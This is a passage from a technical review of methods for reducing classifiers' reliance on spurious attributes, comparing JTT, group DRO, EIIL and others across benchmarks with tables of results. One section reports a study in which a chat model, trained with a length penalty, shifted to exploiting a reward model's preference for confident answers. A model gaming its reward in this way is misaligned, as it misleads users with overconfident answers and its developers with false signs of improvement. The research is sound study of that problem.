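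When the first model trains for much longer, JTT has little effect on reliance on either spurious attribute. With 40, 50 or 60 epochs, the range that works on Waterbirds, all three of JTT's gaps on UrbanCars were within two points of ERM's. The first model had probably fitted nearly every training image by then, leaving few errors to upweight.

With the one-epoch model, JTT's accuracy on images where only the object misleads fell slightly, from 86.4% to 82.6%, or about ten images if the test set has 250 of that kind. Its accuracy where both attributes mislead rose from 28.4% to 55.8%, so JTT was a clear though uneven improvement overall. EIIL's loss of 15.6 points on images with a misleading object is much more serious, and *Learning from Failure* gained almost nothing on average.

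These results may also slightly overstate how well the methods work in practice. Li and colleagues chose when to stop training using validation labels for both attributes, which a user who didn't know about the second attribute wouldn't have.

### Group labels for only one attribute

The trade-off also occurs without a first model, when a method has perfect labels for one attribute and none for the other. Li and colleagues trained group DRO with three sets of labels. In the runs with labels for one attribute, the validation labels also covered only that attribute. The values in the last column are again calculated.

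| Labels given to group DRO | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap | Average over the four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 | 84% |
| Background only | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 | 75% |
| Object only | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 | 74% |

With labels for one attribute, group DRO nearly closes that attribute's accuracy gap but more than doubles the gap for the other. Its average accuracy is no better than ERM's, so on a balanced test set it only moves errors from some groups to others. Accuracy on examples where both attributes are misleading still rises by about ten points, as Alavi's rule predicts for the worst case.

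Li and colleagues got their most extreme result from subsampling, which discards data until every group is the size of the smallest one. With labels for the object only, this left 800 images, and the background gap widened to −60.2. The model correctly classified about a third of the images with a misleading background. With labels for both attributes, the smallest group had ten images, so only 80 remained. In-distribution accuracy fell to 71.1%, but the combined gap shrank to −6.3.

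Last-layer retraining changed both gaps less. With background labels, it narrowed the background gap to −9.8 and widened the object gap to −13.6. Refitting one layer on fixed features probably limits how much the model can shift its reliance from one attribute to the other, which makes it the safer choice when some attributes are unknown.

### A repetition in 2026

Alavi rebuilt UrbanCars with the original code and reran each method three times. JTT again used a first model trained for one epoch and an upweight factor of 100.

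| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 98.5% | −8.3 | −10.1 | −61.4 |
| JTT | 92.2% | −1.2 | −16.4 | −16.5 |
| EIIL | 98.0% | −7.2 | −10.1 | −55.9 |

JTT's trade-off appeared again and was larger. Its accuracy fell by 12.6 points where only the object is misleading and rose by 38.6 points where both attributes are. EIIL hardly differed from ERM, so its large trade-off in the original experiments may depend on the training settings. Alavi used the same optimizer for every method and didn't tune them individually, which could also explain the difference.

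The background gap overstates JTT's improvement over ERM. Accuracy on images where only the background misleads was 90.2% for ERM and 91.0% for JTT, so the gap closed mainly because in-distribution accuracy fell by 6.3 points.

In this run, JTT's object gap and combined gap are almost equal, and its background gap is close to zero. The linear rule gives the same pattern once the background's correlation is gone, because a misleading background then makes no difference on average, whether or not the object is also misleading.

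Alavi also swapped the object in each test image for one of the other type, which changed 18.0% of ERM's predictions and 13.7% of JTT's. By this direct test, JTT's model relied less on the object than ERM's did, although its object gap was wider. This favours the explanation that the gap widened because JTT's model lost the background's help, rather than because it learned to use the object more. But the background still mattered, since swapping it changed 14.6% of JTT's predictions, against 22.9% of ERM's. Its effects may partly cancel in the average.

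### Heavy weights on a small inferred group

Yang and colleagues explain the trade-off differently. They found that JTT and EIIL assign many of the minority examples in UrbanCars to the majority group. The inferred minority group is therefore small, and weighting it heavily amplifies the weaker correlations within it.

Some of these correlations arise by chance. Suppose each image has 100 other attributes, such as whether the sky is visible, and each has two equally common values that are unrelated to the label. In a set of 50 images from one class, a given attribute has only about a 0.1% chance of splitting 37 to 13 or worse. In a set of 15, the chance of a similarly uneven split, 11 to 4 or worse, is about 12%. About 12 of the 100 attributes would therefore look predictive in the smaller set, and the final model would learn them if those images were heavily weighted.

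The argument is sound for attributes like these, but it fits UrbanCars less well. In UrbanCars, the object's correlation with the label is as strong as the background's, and the rough calculation for JTT's one-epoch model suggests that upweighting lowers the object's correlation from 95% to 80%. Nobody seems to have distinguished between the two explanations by giving the same inferred group different weights.

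SPARE, Yang and colleagues' method, which clusters early outputs, had a background gap of −5.3, an object gap of −3.1 and a combined gap of −8.9. These would be excellent results for a method without group labels on the training set, but they don't match the rest of the paper. The gaps imply an accuracy of 87.7% where both attributes mislead, while the main results table gives 76.9% for the worst group. Alavi, who had to reimplement SPARE from its description, got a combined gap of −45.4 at best. Neither the background gap nor the object gap was wider than ERM's in that rerun, so SPARE avoided the trade-off in both papers, but it may have corrected far less than the original results suggest.

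### Watermarks and other attributes in natural images

UrbanCars images are collages, so Li and colleagues also looked for several spurious attributes in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found that many training images of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. To test whether models rely on this watermark, they built ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a similar transparent watermark on every picture. On ImageNet-W, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across a range of models, accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points.

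Li and colleagues then refitted only the last layer of a ResNet-50 with each method. The watermark gap is the change in accuracy when a picture gets a watermark, and the carton gain is the rise in accuracy on cartons. The texture gap is the drop in accuracy on pictures redrawn in the style of paintings, and the background gap is the drop when objects are put on backgrounds from random classes.

| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Watermark gap | Carton gain | Texture gap | Background gap |
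|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.4% | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| JTT | 76.3% | −26.4 | +32 | −69.5 | −5.6 |
| Learning from Failure | 76.4% | −26.2 | +36 | −69.3 | −5.6 |
| EIIL | 71.6% | −33.5 | +24 | −66.0 | −6.4 |

Li and colleagues count these results as further cases of the trade-off, but the evidence is weak. JTT did slightly worse than ERM on every measure, so it didn't exchange one shortcut for another. Its accuracy gaps changed by one point or less, and the two extra points on cartons amount to a single picture, because ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class. EIIL has a smaller texture gap mainly because its ordinary accuracy is lower. On the redrawn pictures, it got 5.5% right and ERM got 7.0%.

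JTT also had little chance to help in this experiment because its upweight factor was only 5 and the team chose the learning rate by average accuracy. JTT loses its advantage on other datasets too when it is tuned by average accuracy.

In experiments that trained whole networks instead, JTT's watermark gap shrank from −26.6 to −15.7 while its background gap widened from −5.5 to −6.8. This looks more like a trade-off. But several unrelated methods, including simple image augmentations, reduced the watermark gap by about as much, so the new training runs may have caused most of that reduction.

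In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an even smaller effect with a larger network. They fine-tuned a vision transformer, ViT-Large, on nine broad ImageNet classes after adding different watermarks to each class. They then tested it with random backgrounds, random watermarks or both.

| Method | Random background | Random watermark | Both random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.1% | 73.6% | 74.2% |
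| JTT | 77.3% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Learning from Failure | 77.1% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| EIIL | 76.8% | 73.0% | 74.3% |

JTT improved on all three tests, though by 0.6 points at most, and no method gained much on one attribute by losing on the other. This is weak evidence against the trade-off because the methods barely changed the model. If every training image of a class carries one of that class's watermarks, as the description suggests, there are no training examples where the watermark and the class disagree, so an error set can't correct the model's reliance on the watermark.

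In a similar experiment on 200 classes, EIIL lost between 4.8 and 6.3 points on each of the three shifted test sets, while JTT gained about half a point on each. Each method's results again changed in the same direction on every test set, which suggests that a general change in model quality can hide a trade-off or look like one.

### Language models

No one seems to have tested JTT or a similar method on text with several known spurious attributes. Zhao and colleagues included language tasks, but the test sets for those tasks measured only one kind of attribute, word overlap between two sentences.

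The closest result comes from training language models with reward models, networks that score answers according to human preferences. Reward models often favour longer answers, and developers correct for this by penalising length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, four times at each of several penalty strengths. They cite the UrbanCars work as a precedent.

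| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence that the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the original model's levels, so the penalty caused the decline in TriviaQA accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the training stopped exploiting the reward model's preference for length and began exploiting its preference for confident answers.

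They also argue that developers would usually miss such a change. A reward model can pass every test on a fixed set of answers and still push a new model toward a different bias, because training produces answers unlike those in the tests. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough about other features to rule out such a shift. Similarly, someone who measured only the background gap on UrbanCars would have judged group DRO with background labels a success.

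The comparison with error sets is limited because length and confidence are properties of the model's own answers, not of its training inputs, and there is no minority group to find. Length and confidence are also more directly linked than a background and a fireplug. A model trained to write less may drop its hedges first, which would make it sound more confident even if the reward model didn't reward confidence.

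## Methods for several spurious attributes at once

To correct two shortcuts together, a method has to add enough weight to the examples that conflict with each one. In UrbanCars, where the background and a nearby object are both spurious attributes, the background alone conflicts with the label in 380 training images, the object alone in 380, and both in 20. Weighting the images with one conflict by 19, those with two by 361, and the rest by 1 would give all four combinations the same total weight, and neither attribute would then predict the label.

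A single error set could in principle do the same. If it held all 780 of these images, upweighting them by a factor of 361 would make the background and the object each match the label in exactly half of the training weight. But the first model's errors do not form such a set. After one epoch, the model probably misclassifies about three times as many images with a misleading background as with a misleading object, so a factor that corrects one attribute is wrong for the other. A method therefore has to tell the two kinds of image apart or find them in roughly equal proportion.

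### Group labels for every attribute

If every training image is labeled for both attributes, the separation is trivial, but results still vary widely. The table shows accuracy on UrbanCars for methods that had these labels. ERM gets 28.4% on images where both attributes are misleading.

| Method | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy where both attributes mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | 89.7% | 44.5% |
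| Subsampling to the smallest group | 71.1% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | 75.2% |
| Upweighting small groups | 93.4% | 80.0% |
| LISA, which blends images from different groups | 94.6% | 80.8% |
| Multi-objective optimization | 91.8% | 87.6% |
| Domain-independent training | 89.0% | 89.4% |

Domain-independent training fits a separate final layer for each combination of attribute values on top of shared features. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, it came close to removing both shortcuts, with a background gap of −2.2 and an object gap of −1.0, but it lost 8.6 points of in-distribution accuracy.

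Each additional binary attribute doubles the number of groups, while the smallest group shrinks much faster. Suppose 8,000 images have independent attributes that each match the label 95% of the time. On average, one attribute fails to match the label on 400 images, two both fail to match on 20, and three all fail to match on one. With four attributes, it would take 160,000 images to expect one on which all four fail to match.

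Alavi's cat-and-dog task has four spurious attributes and 8,000 training images. On this task, worst-group accuracy was 34.4% for group DRO and 43.6% for last-layer retraining, both worse than guessing. Editing the training images to randomize all four attributes gave 70.9%, close to the 73% or so that the small network can reach from the animals alone.

### Balancing the losses of the groups

The multi-objective method in the table comes from *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024). It first marks each training image yes or no for each attribute, according to whether the image has the value most common in its class. Images with the same marks form a group, regardless of class. UrbanCars then has four groups instead of eight, each containing both kinds of car.

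A training step that strengthens a shortcut lowers the loss in the groups where that attribute matches and raises it in the others. The method looks for steps that avoid this conflict. It gives each group g a positive weight w_g, with all the weights adding up to one, and trains the network on the weighted sum of the group losses L_g. Every few steps it also adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\sum_g w_g L_g(\theta) \;+\; \lambda\,\Big\|\sum_g w_g \nabla L_g(\theta)\Big\|^2$$

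The second term is the squared length of the combined gradient. The weights that minimize it give a step that lowers every group's loss at once, if such a step exists. The multiplier λ grows during training, so this term gains influence.

The first term moves weight toward the groups with the lowest loss, the opposite of what group DRO does. Kim and colleagues argue that this is useful here because a network soon memorizes the tiny group where every attribute misleads, so that group has the lowest training loss and the worst test accuracy. Their ablation suggests that the first term matters little. On a dataset of faces, average accuracy over the groups was 79.2% with fixed equal weights, 77.3% with the first term alone, 82.3% with the second alone and 82.9% with both.

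MultiCelebA is the best test so far on unedited photographs. The task is to recognise high cheekbones, with gender and age as spurious attributes. Kim and colleagues subsampled CelebA until each attribute matched the label in 95.3% of the training images and neither matched in 0.22%. The last column below is the unweighted average of the other four.

| Method | Attribute labels in training | Neither misleads | Only age misleads | Only gender misleads | Both mislead | Average |
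|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 98.2% | 89.2% | 58.2% | 19.0% | 66% |
| JTT | none | 76.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 51.9% | 63% |
| Learning from Failure | none | 79.8% | 71.7% | 80.2% | 71.5% | 76% |
| Last-layer retraining | both | 91.3% | 83.6% | 46.7% | 28.5% | 63% |
| Group DRO | both | 81.2% | 81.2% | 76.7% | 74.6% | 78% |
| Upweighting small groups | both | 79.0% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 78.7% | 79% |
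| Kim and colleagues | both | 82.4% | 85.1% | 81.7% | 82.6% | 83% |

JTT lost 28 points of accuracy where only age is misleading, but it also lost 22 where neither attribute is, so most of the drop was general rather than a shift from one shortcut to the other. *Learning from Failure* did better than JTT, although it gained nothing on average on UrbanCars. The ranking of methods on UrbanCars may therefore be a poor guide to their ranking on other data.

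### Altering the images

Someone who knows which attributes are spurious can change them in the images instead of labelling them. Li and colleagues' Last Layer Ensemble takes this approach.

1. For each known shortcut, choose an alteration that disrupts it. On UrbanCars, these are swapping backgrounds and swapping objects between the two classes.
2. Train one final layer on the unaltered images and one on each type of altered image, all on top of the same features.
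3. Train a further layer to recognise which alteration an image has had.
4. At test time, combine the final layers' outputs, weighting each by the probability that the image belongs to its type.

On UrbanCars, the method reached 96.7% in-distribution accuracy, with a background gap of −2.1 points, an object gap of −2.7 and a combined gap of −5.9. It was therefore right on 90.8% of images where both attributes mislead, and it lowered in-distribution accuracy by less than a point.

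Li and colleagues keep the final layers separate because alterations can work against each other. For example, redrawing a photo in the style of a painting can make a watermark stand out more. Their three alterations on ImageNet were adding watermarks, changing textures and replacing backgrounds. The next table uses the measures from their earlier ImageNet comparison and adds a rendition gap, the loss of accuracy on artworks, cartoons and similar depictions of the same classes.

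| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Watermark gap | Carton gain | Texture gap | Rendition gap | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.4% | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −56.2 | −5.2 |
| Watermark alteration only | 76.3% | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −56.2 | −5.3 |
| Texture alteration only | 75.9% | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −53.2 | −5.7 |
| Background alteration only | 76.0% | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −54.5 | −4.7 |
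| All three, one final layer | 76.0% | −6.7 | +18 | −66.8 | −52.6 | −5.1 |
| All three, layers averaged equally | 75.8% | −17.8 | +36 | −66.5 | −53.6 | −4.8 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −54.9 | −3.8 |

Last Layer Ensemble narrowed every gap. A single layer trained on all three alterations did almost as well on watermarks, so the altered images themselves account for much of the gain there. The ensemble clearly helped with textures. It needs the layer that recognises alterations, since averaging the final layers equally brought back most of the watermark gap.

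The gains are largest where the test images resemble the altered training images. The texture test uses the same style-transfer technique as the training. The renditions are mostly real drawings and objects, and on them the ensemble improved on ERM by only 1.3 points. The method probably helps with the kinds of shift used in training and much less with others. It needs no attribute labels for training, but someone has to know every shortcut in advance and have a way to alter it.

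Alavi's method, PEEL, tries to relax the first requirement. It applies candidate edits, such as a new background, and measures how far each one moves the model's output compared with edits known to be irrelevant. It then checks a sample of the edited images for damage to the object and retrains on the rest. A mistake-driven version also proposes the candidate edits. It compares held-out images that the model gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with training images that it classifies confidently. Language models then turn the differences into hypotheses about the context. This version uses the first model's errors to help identify the shortcut rather than to choose which images to upweight.

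On UrbanCars, the mistake-driven version identified both attributes. Its worst-group accuracy was 94.1% when it could choose from the exact edits used to build the dataset, compared with 20.0% for ERM and 80.5% for group DRO in the same experiments. With edits from an image generator, its accuracy was 72.0%, about the same as JTT's 71.2%, and varied from 64.8% to 76.8% between runs. Only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed the check changed the type of background, so finding the shortcuts seems to be easier than removing them from a picture. On CelebA, the generated edits gave 42.8%, slightly worse than ERM.

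A faulty check can also undo the benefit. On Alavi's watermarked version of Waterbirds, correcting only the background gave 93.4%. When 5% of the edited images showed a bird of the wrong class, the result fell to 63.4%.

### Inferring the groups without labels

*ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) infers groups from heatmaps that show how much each pixel of a validation image contributed to a trained model's prediction. It clusters the heatmaps, combines each cluster with the class label to form groups, and refits the model's last layer on equal numbers of images from every group. It uses no attribute labels and chooses the number of clusters automatically.

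| Method on UrbanCars | Attribute labels | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | −8.2 | −14.2 | −69.0 |
| Clustering features (GEORGE), then refitting | none | −7.0 | −15.4 | −63.4 |
| ExMap, then refitting | none | −5.9 | −9.9 | −30.7 |
| Refitting with background labels | background | −0.3 | −29.2 | −33.2 |
| Refitting with both labels | both | −4.6 | −5.4 | −14.2 |

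ExMap narrowed all three gaps, and clustering features did not, but it is less clear whether the heatmaps caused the improvement. Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars validation set so that neither attribute predicts the label, and refitting on such data should weaken both shortcuts even without groups. If Chakraborty and colleagues refitted on that set, their clusters may have added nothing. But refitting with background labels doubled the object gap, which should not happen on balanced data. A run that used only class labels would have shown whether the clusters helped.

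Heatmaps also suit UrbanCars unusually well, because the object is always to the right of the car. In ordinary photographs a cue can appear anywhere, so heatmaps of images that share a shortcut may look quite different. Chakraborty and colleagues note that their method works less well on Waterbirds pictures that also contain people or other birds.

SPARE, which clusters a network's outputs early in training, has a stronger theoretical case. If the formula that Yang and colleagues derived for early training is extended to two attributes as strong as the car itself, the output toward the correct class on UrbanCars would be 1.40 when both attributes match the label, 0.50 when one conflicts with it and −0.40 when both do. Two clusters would then probably separate the images where both attributes match from the rest. The second cluster would contain both kinds of conflict in equal numbers, a set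 that a first model's errors fail to provide. With the sampling strength that Yang and colleagues used on UrbanCars, each attribute would match the label in about 54% of the sampled images.

This may be why Yang and colleagues reported such small gaps on UrbanCars, although Alavi's reruns found a combined gap as wide as −59.1. SPARE also used validation labels for both attributes to choose the clustering epoch.

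ShortcutProbe (2025) did best on UrbanCars among the methods in Alavi's comparison that use neither attribute labels nor edited images. It searches a trained network's features for misleading directions and retrains the network to ignore them, using only the class labels of the validation set. Its gaps were −3.1, −3.3 and −2.9, and its worst-group accuracy was 88.5%, eight points above group DRO with full labels. The balanced validation set may again explain part of this, but it cannot explain all of it, because ShortcutProbe also reached 82.4% on CelebA, where the validation set is as skewed as the training set.

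The method did not help on Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures in which breed correlates with background. Its worst-group accuracy matched ERM's on one version (55.1%) and was slightly lower on another (32.7% against 34.1%). Some methods can narrow every gap on UrbanCars without attribute labels, but none has yet done so reliably across datasets.

### Training that targets no particular attribute

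MiMu, a method from Zhao and colleagues, discourages a transformer from depending heavily on any one part of its input, and does not try to find groups.

1. Train a source model with an extra penalty on confident wrong predictions.
2. Train a target model of the same design on the labels and on the source model's softened predictions.
3. Hide a random 10% to 20% of the positions in the target model's attention, so that it cannot always rely on the same region.
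4. Pull the remaining attention weights toward those of the source model.
5. Adjust the target model's probabilities so that its confidence matches its accuracy.

They tested it on two sets of ImageNet classes with added watermarks.

| Test images | ERM | MiMu |
|---|---|---|
| Nine classes, ordinary | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Nine classes, random background | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| Nine classes, random watermark | 73.6% | 80.4% |
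| Nine classes, both random | 74.2% | 78.7% |
| 200 classes, ordinary | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| 200 classes, random background | 62.1% | 64.0% |
| 200 classes, renditions | 38.8% | 42.5% |
| 200 classes, renditions with watermark | 38.2% | 42.1% |

MiMu improved on every shifted test set with almost no loss elsewhere, so it avoided the trade-off. But the improvements are modest, and accuracy on the nine classes is still 19 points lower when both cues are random. The source model alone produced most of the gain on that test, reaching 77.9%. Zhao and colleagues also appear to have chosen the share of hidden positions based on accuracy on the shifted tests, which would make the results somewhat optimistic.

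The results on text are more mixed. On a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, which uses pairs with many words in common, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 54.6% on pairs with different meanings but fell from 85.2% to 69.8% on true duplicates. MiMu has no results on UrbanCars, so its numbers cannot be compared with those of the other methods.

Pretraining on far more data also targets no particular attribute, and its results are mixed. Li and colleagues tested a vision transformer pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, refitting only its final layer on ImageNet. Its rendition gap was −19.8, compared with −50.4 for the same architecture trained on ImageNet alone, but its background gap was wider, at −10.4 compared with −5.4. Fine-tuning the whole network eliminated the difference in background gap, though the texture gap stayed wider than with ordinary training.

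### An unknown number of attributes

Real data does not come with a list of its spurious attributes, so Kim and colleagues tested what happens when one is missed. On MultiCelebA, they measured a third attribute, whether the mouth is slightly open, which none of the methods had labels for. Their method was right on 82.6% of faces where gender and age both mislead, but on only 70.0% of those where the mouth misleads as well. On the latter faces, the next best method reached 65.8% and ERM 11.1%. Correcting for the two labelled attributes therefore still helped a great deal when the third was left uncorrected.

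Alavi's results with eight artificial attributes are less encouraging. Randomizing four of them lowered accuracy by an average of 42 points on images whose only misleading attributes were among the other four. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of the 15 such groups and improved in none. On these images, the corrected attributes had been outweighing the misleading ones, and randomizing them removed that support.

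Alavi's linear model gives a simple condition for when the attributes left over do no harm. With p and ρ_j again the shares of training examples on which the core feature and spurious attribute j point to the right label, the model classifies every group correctly when

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \;>\; \sum_{j\ \text{uncorrected}} \log\frac{\rho_j}{1-\rho_j}$$

If two attributes that each match the label 95% of the time go uncorrected, the core feature must be right on more than 99.7% of the training data to outweigh them. With three attributes that each match 70% of the time, it needs to be right on only 93%. A method could therefore succeed by finding only the strong attributes. For the same reason, UrbanCars, which has two independent and equally strong cues, may be harder than a natural dataset with many weak ones.

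Every method needs some outside information. If every urban car in the training set stood beside a fireplug, the same images could equally be used to train a model to recognise fireplugs, and nothing in them would show which feature to keep. The methods above get this information from attribute labels, a list of shortcuts to alter, a validation set where the correlations are weaker, or an assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn or confined to a small region.

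## Detecting the failure with few or no group labels

For JTT, the outside information is a validation set with group labels, which can also be used to check whether the error set helps. JTT with an upweight factor of 1 is ERM, so if the best factor on the validation set is near 1, or JTT's gain over ERM is no larger than the difference between two ERM runs, the error set probably missed the minority group.

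### Tuning for average accuracy

Liu and colleagues tuned three methods that use no group labels in training, once by worst-group validation accuracy and once by average validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
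| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When JTT was tuned for average accuracy, its worst-group accuracy was lower than that of an ERM model tuned for the worst group, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. The settings that give JTT its best worst-group accuracy lower average accuracy by several points, so tuning for average accuracy rules them out. Liu and colleagues found that this tuning typically chose a weaker ℓ2 penalty and more training epochs. JTT's two models share most of their settings, so the first model probably also fits more minority examples and leaves fewer of them in the error set.

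*Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) found a similar drop in worst-group accuracy with a different method. Its rule for setting the strength of a training penalty used no group labels, and in all five runs it chose the value with the lowest average validation loss. Compared with continuing the training, average accuracy rose by 2.1 points, but worst-group accuracy fell by 12.6 points (interval 3.7 to 21.6).

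Published comparisons can hide a method's dependence on group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chose the final model for every method by worst-group accuracy, including methods designed to work without group labels. This makes the comparison fair, but the results do not show how well those methods perform when no group labels are available.

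### How many group labels are enough

Liu and colleagues also tuned JTT on random subsets of the validation set. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022) compares those results with the results of SSA and of CROIS, the method it introduces. SSA and CROIS both train on the labels that JTT uses for tuning. CROIS refits the last layer with group DRO on half of the labeled examples and chooses settings on the other half.

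| Dataset | Method | All validation labels | 20% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | JTT | 86.7% | 84.0% | 86.9% | 76.0% |
| Waterbirds | SSA | 89.0% | 88.9% | 88.9% | 87.1% |
| Waterbirds | CROIS | 90.9% | 90.4% | 88.2% | 87.8% |
| CelebA | JTT | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.2% |
| CelebA | SSA | 89.8% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | CROIS | 88.5% | 89.6% | 87.6% | 87.3% |

JTT needs few labels, though its accuracy on Waterbirds drops with only 5% of them. That sample has about 60 pictures, of which about seven are waterbirds on land, so a single picture changes the measured accuracy on that group by 14 points. JTT still did well on CelebA, where the sample has only about nine blond men. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues tried only one and two epochs for the first model on CelebA, which left little room for a bad choice.

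SSA and CROIS did better with 5% of the group labels than JTT did with all of them. So anyone with even a few dozen group labels should probably train on some of them, for example by refitting the last layer.

Worst-group accuracy can be too noisy to tune on. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), which proposes an algorithm for learning across many groups, tested this on an artificial problem where the settings that minimize total loss differ from those that minimize worst-group loss. Tuning for worst-group loss reduced that loss with 26,000 training points per run, but with 260 it could give a higher worst-group loss than tuning for total loss.

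Worst-group accuracy is also noisier when there are many groups, because the lowest of many estimates is often low by chance. On datasets with many groups, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) got better worst-group test accuracy by tuning for the average accuracy of the three worst groups than by tuning for the worst group alone. In one of those settings, even tuning for ordinary accuracy worked slightly better.

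Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested correction methods under harder conditions than the standard benchmarks, with little data and a validation set that contained the same spurious correlation, as happens when a biased dataset is split at random. They concluded that the shortage of minority examples made tuning unreliable. They also tried to obtain group labels automatically with SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps showing which pixels influenced each prediction, but it worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

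### What a labelled validation set misses

A validation set reveals failures only on annotated attributes. On UrbanCars, a set labelled only for background would not show a widening object gap. The choice of groups also limits what a correction can achieve. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared ways of dividing the same data into groups. Across four datasets, a division gave better results on unbiased test data when reweighting its groups could bring the training data closer to the unbiased distribution.

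Wrong validation labels are a second blind spot, because the search then favours models that reproduce the errors.

Some groups may also be missing from the data. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, using photographs of a robot arm holding coloured objects, where the task is to recognise the object's shape. In the training and validation sets, each shape appears in only some of the six colours, while the test set contains every combination equally often.

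| Colours seen with each shape | Share of combinations seen | ERM | JTT | Group DRO | uLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 48.9% | 46.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 67.8% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 82.2% | 98.1% |

The accuracy of ERM, JTT and group DRO stays close to the share of combinations that appear in training, as if they got those right and nearly all the others wrong. The validation set also lacked the missing combinations, so it could not have revealed this, and reweighting could not have fixed it without training examples of them to upweight. uLA, the method Tsirigotis and colleagues propose, starts from a network pretrained without labels, and they attribute its gain on this task to the pretraining.

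### Why inputs and labels alone are not enough

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that the groups cannot be inferred from training data without group annotations unless further assumptions are made. Their example is a dataset of handwritten digits, each coloured red or green, with two possible labels. The digit's shape indicates the correct label in 75% of the examples, and its colour does so in 85%.

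| Shape points to the label | Colour points to the label | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 63.75% |
| yes | no | 11.25% |
| no | yes | 21.25% |
| no | no | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce exactly these shares, each by mixing equal amounts of data from two sources.

- **Shape is the true feature.** The label follows the shape, with 25% errors. The colour is then chosen to match the label 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other.
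- **Colour is the true feature.** The label follows the colour, with 15% errors. The shape is then chosen to match the label 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

A first model that relies on colour, the more reliable cue, misclassifies the 15% of examples where colour points to the wrong label. Upweighting those examples by a factor of 5.7 makes colour useless and leaves shape as the best predictor. That is the right correction if colour is spurious, but the wrong one if the model should use colour. The error set is the same in both cases, so no calculation on it can distinguish them.

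Lin and colleagues built both versions and tested several methods on data where the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. EIIL is the clearest case. IRM (invariant risk minimization) looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every source, and they gave it the source of each example.

| Method | Told the source | Test accuracy, shape is true | Test accuracy, colour is true |
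|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL relied on shape in both versions, and ERM and *Learning from Failure* relied mostly on colour. Only IRM did well on both.

By the general theorem, whenever data mixes several sources and has a spurious feature related to the label, a second process can generate the same distribution of inputs and labels. The true features of this second process include some of the original process's spurious features. Lin and colleagues note that methods such as JTT get around this by assuming that the first model relies heavily on the spurious feature, and they warn that this assumption may not hold.

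Despite the theorem, anyone who knows that the task is to recognise birds can rule out the background as the explanation, and that knowledge is far easier to get than thousands of group labels. Lin and colleagues also suggest using information that often comes with the data, such as the time or place of collection. Their method, ZIN, uses this information to divide the data into sources and then looks for features that are stable across them.

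### Substitutes for worst-group accuracy

The best-known substitute is worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class the model handles worst. It needs only class labels. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models for *Change is Hard* (2023) and compared several rules for when to stop training. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with stopping at the best possible moment.

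| Rule | CelebA | MetaShift | Average over six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Smallest difference between class accuracies | 6.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Highest overall accuracy | 18.6 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

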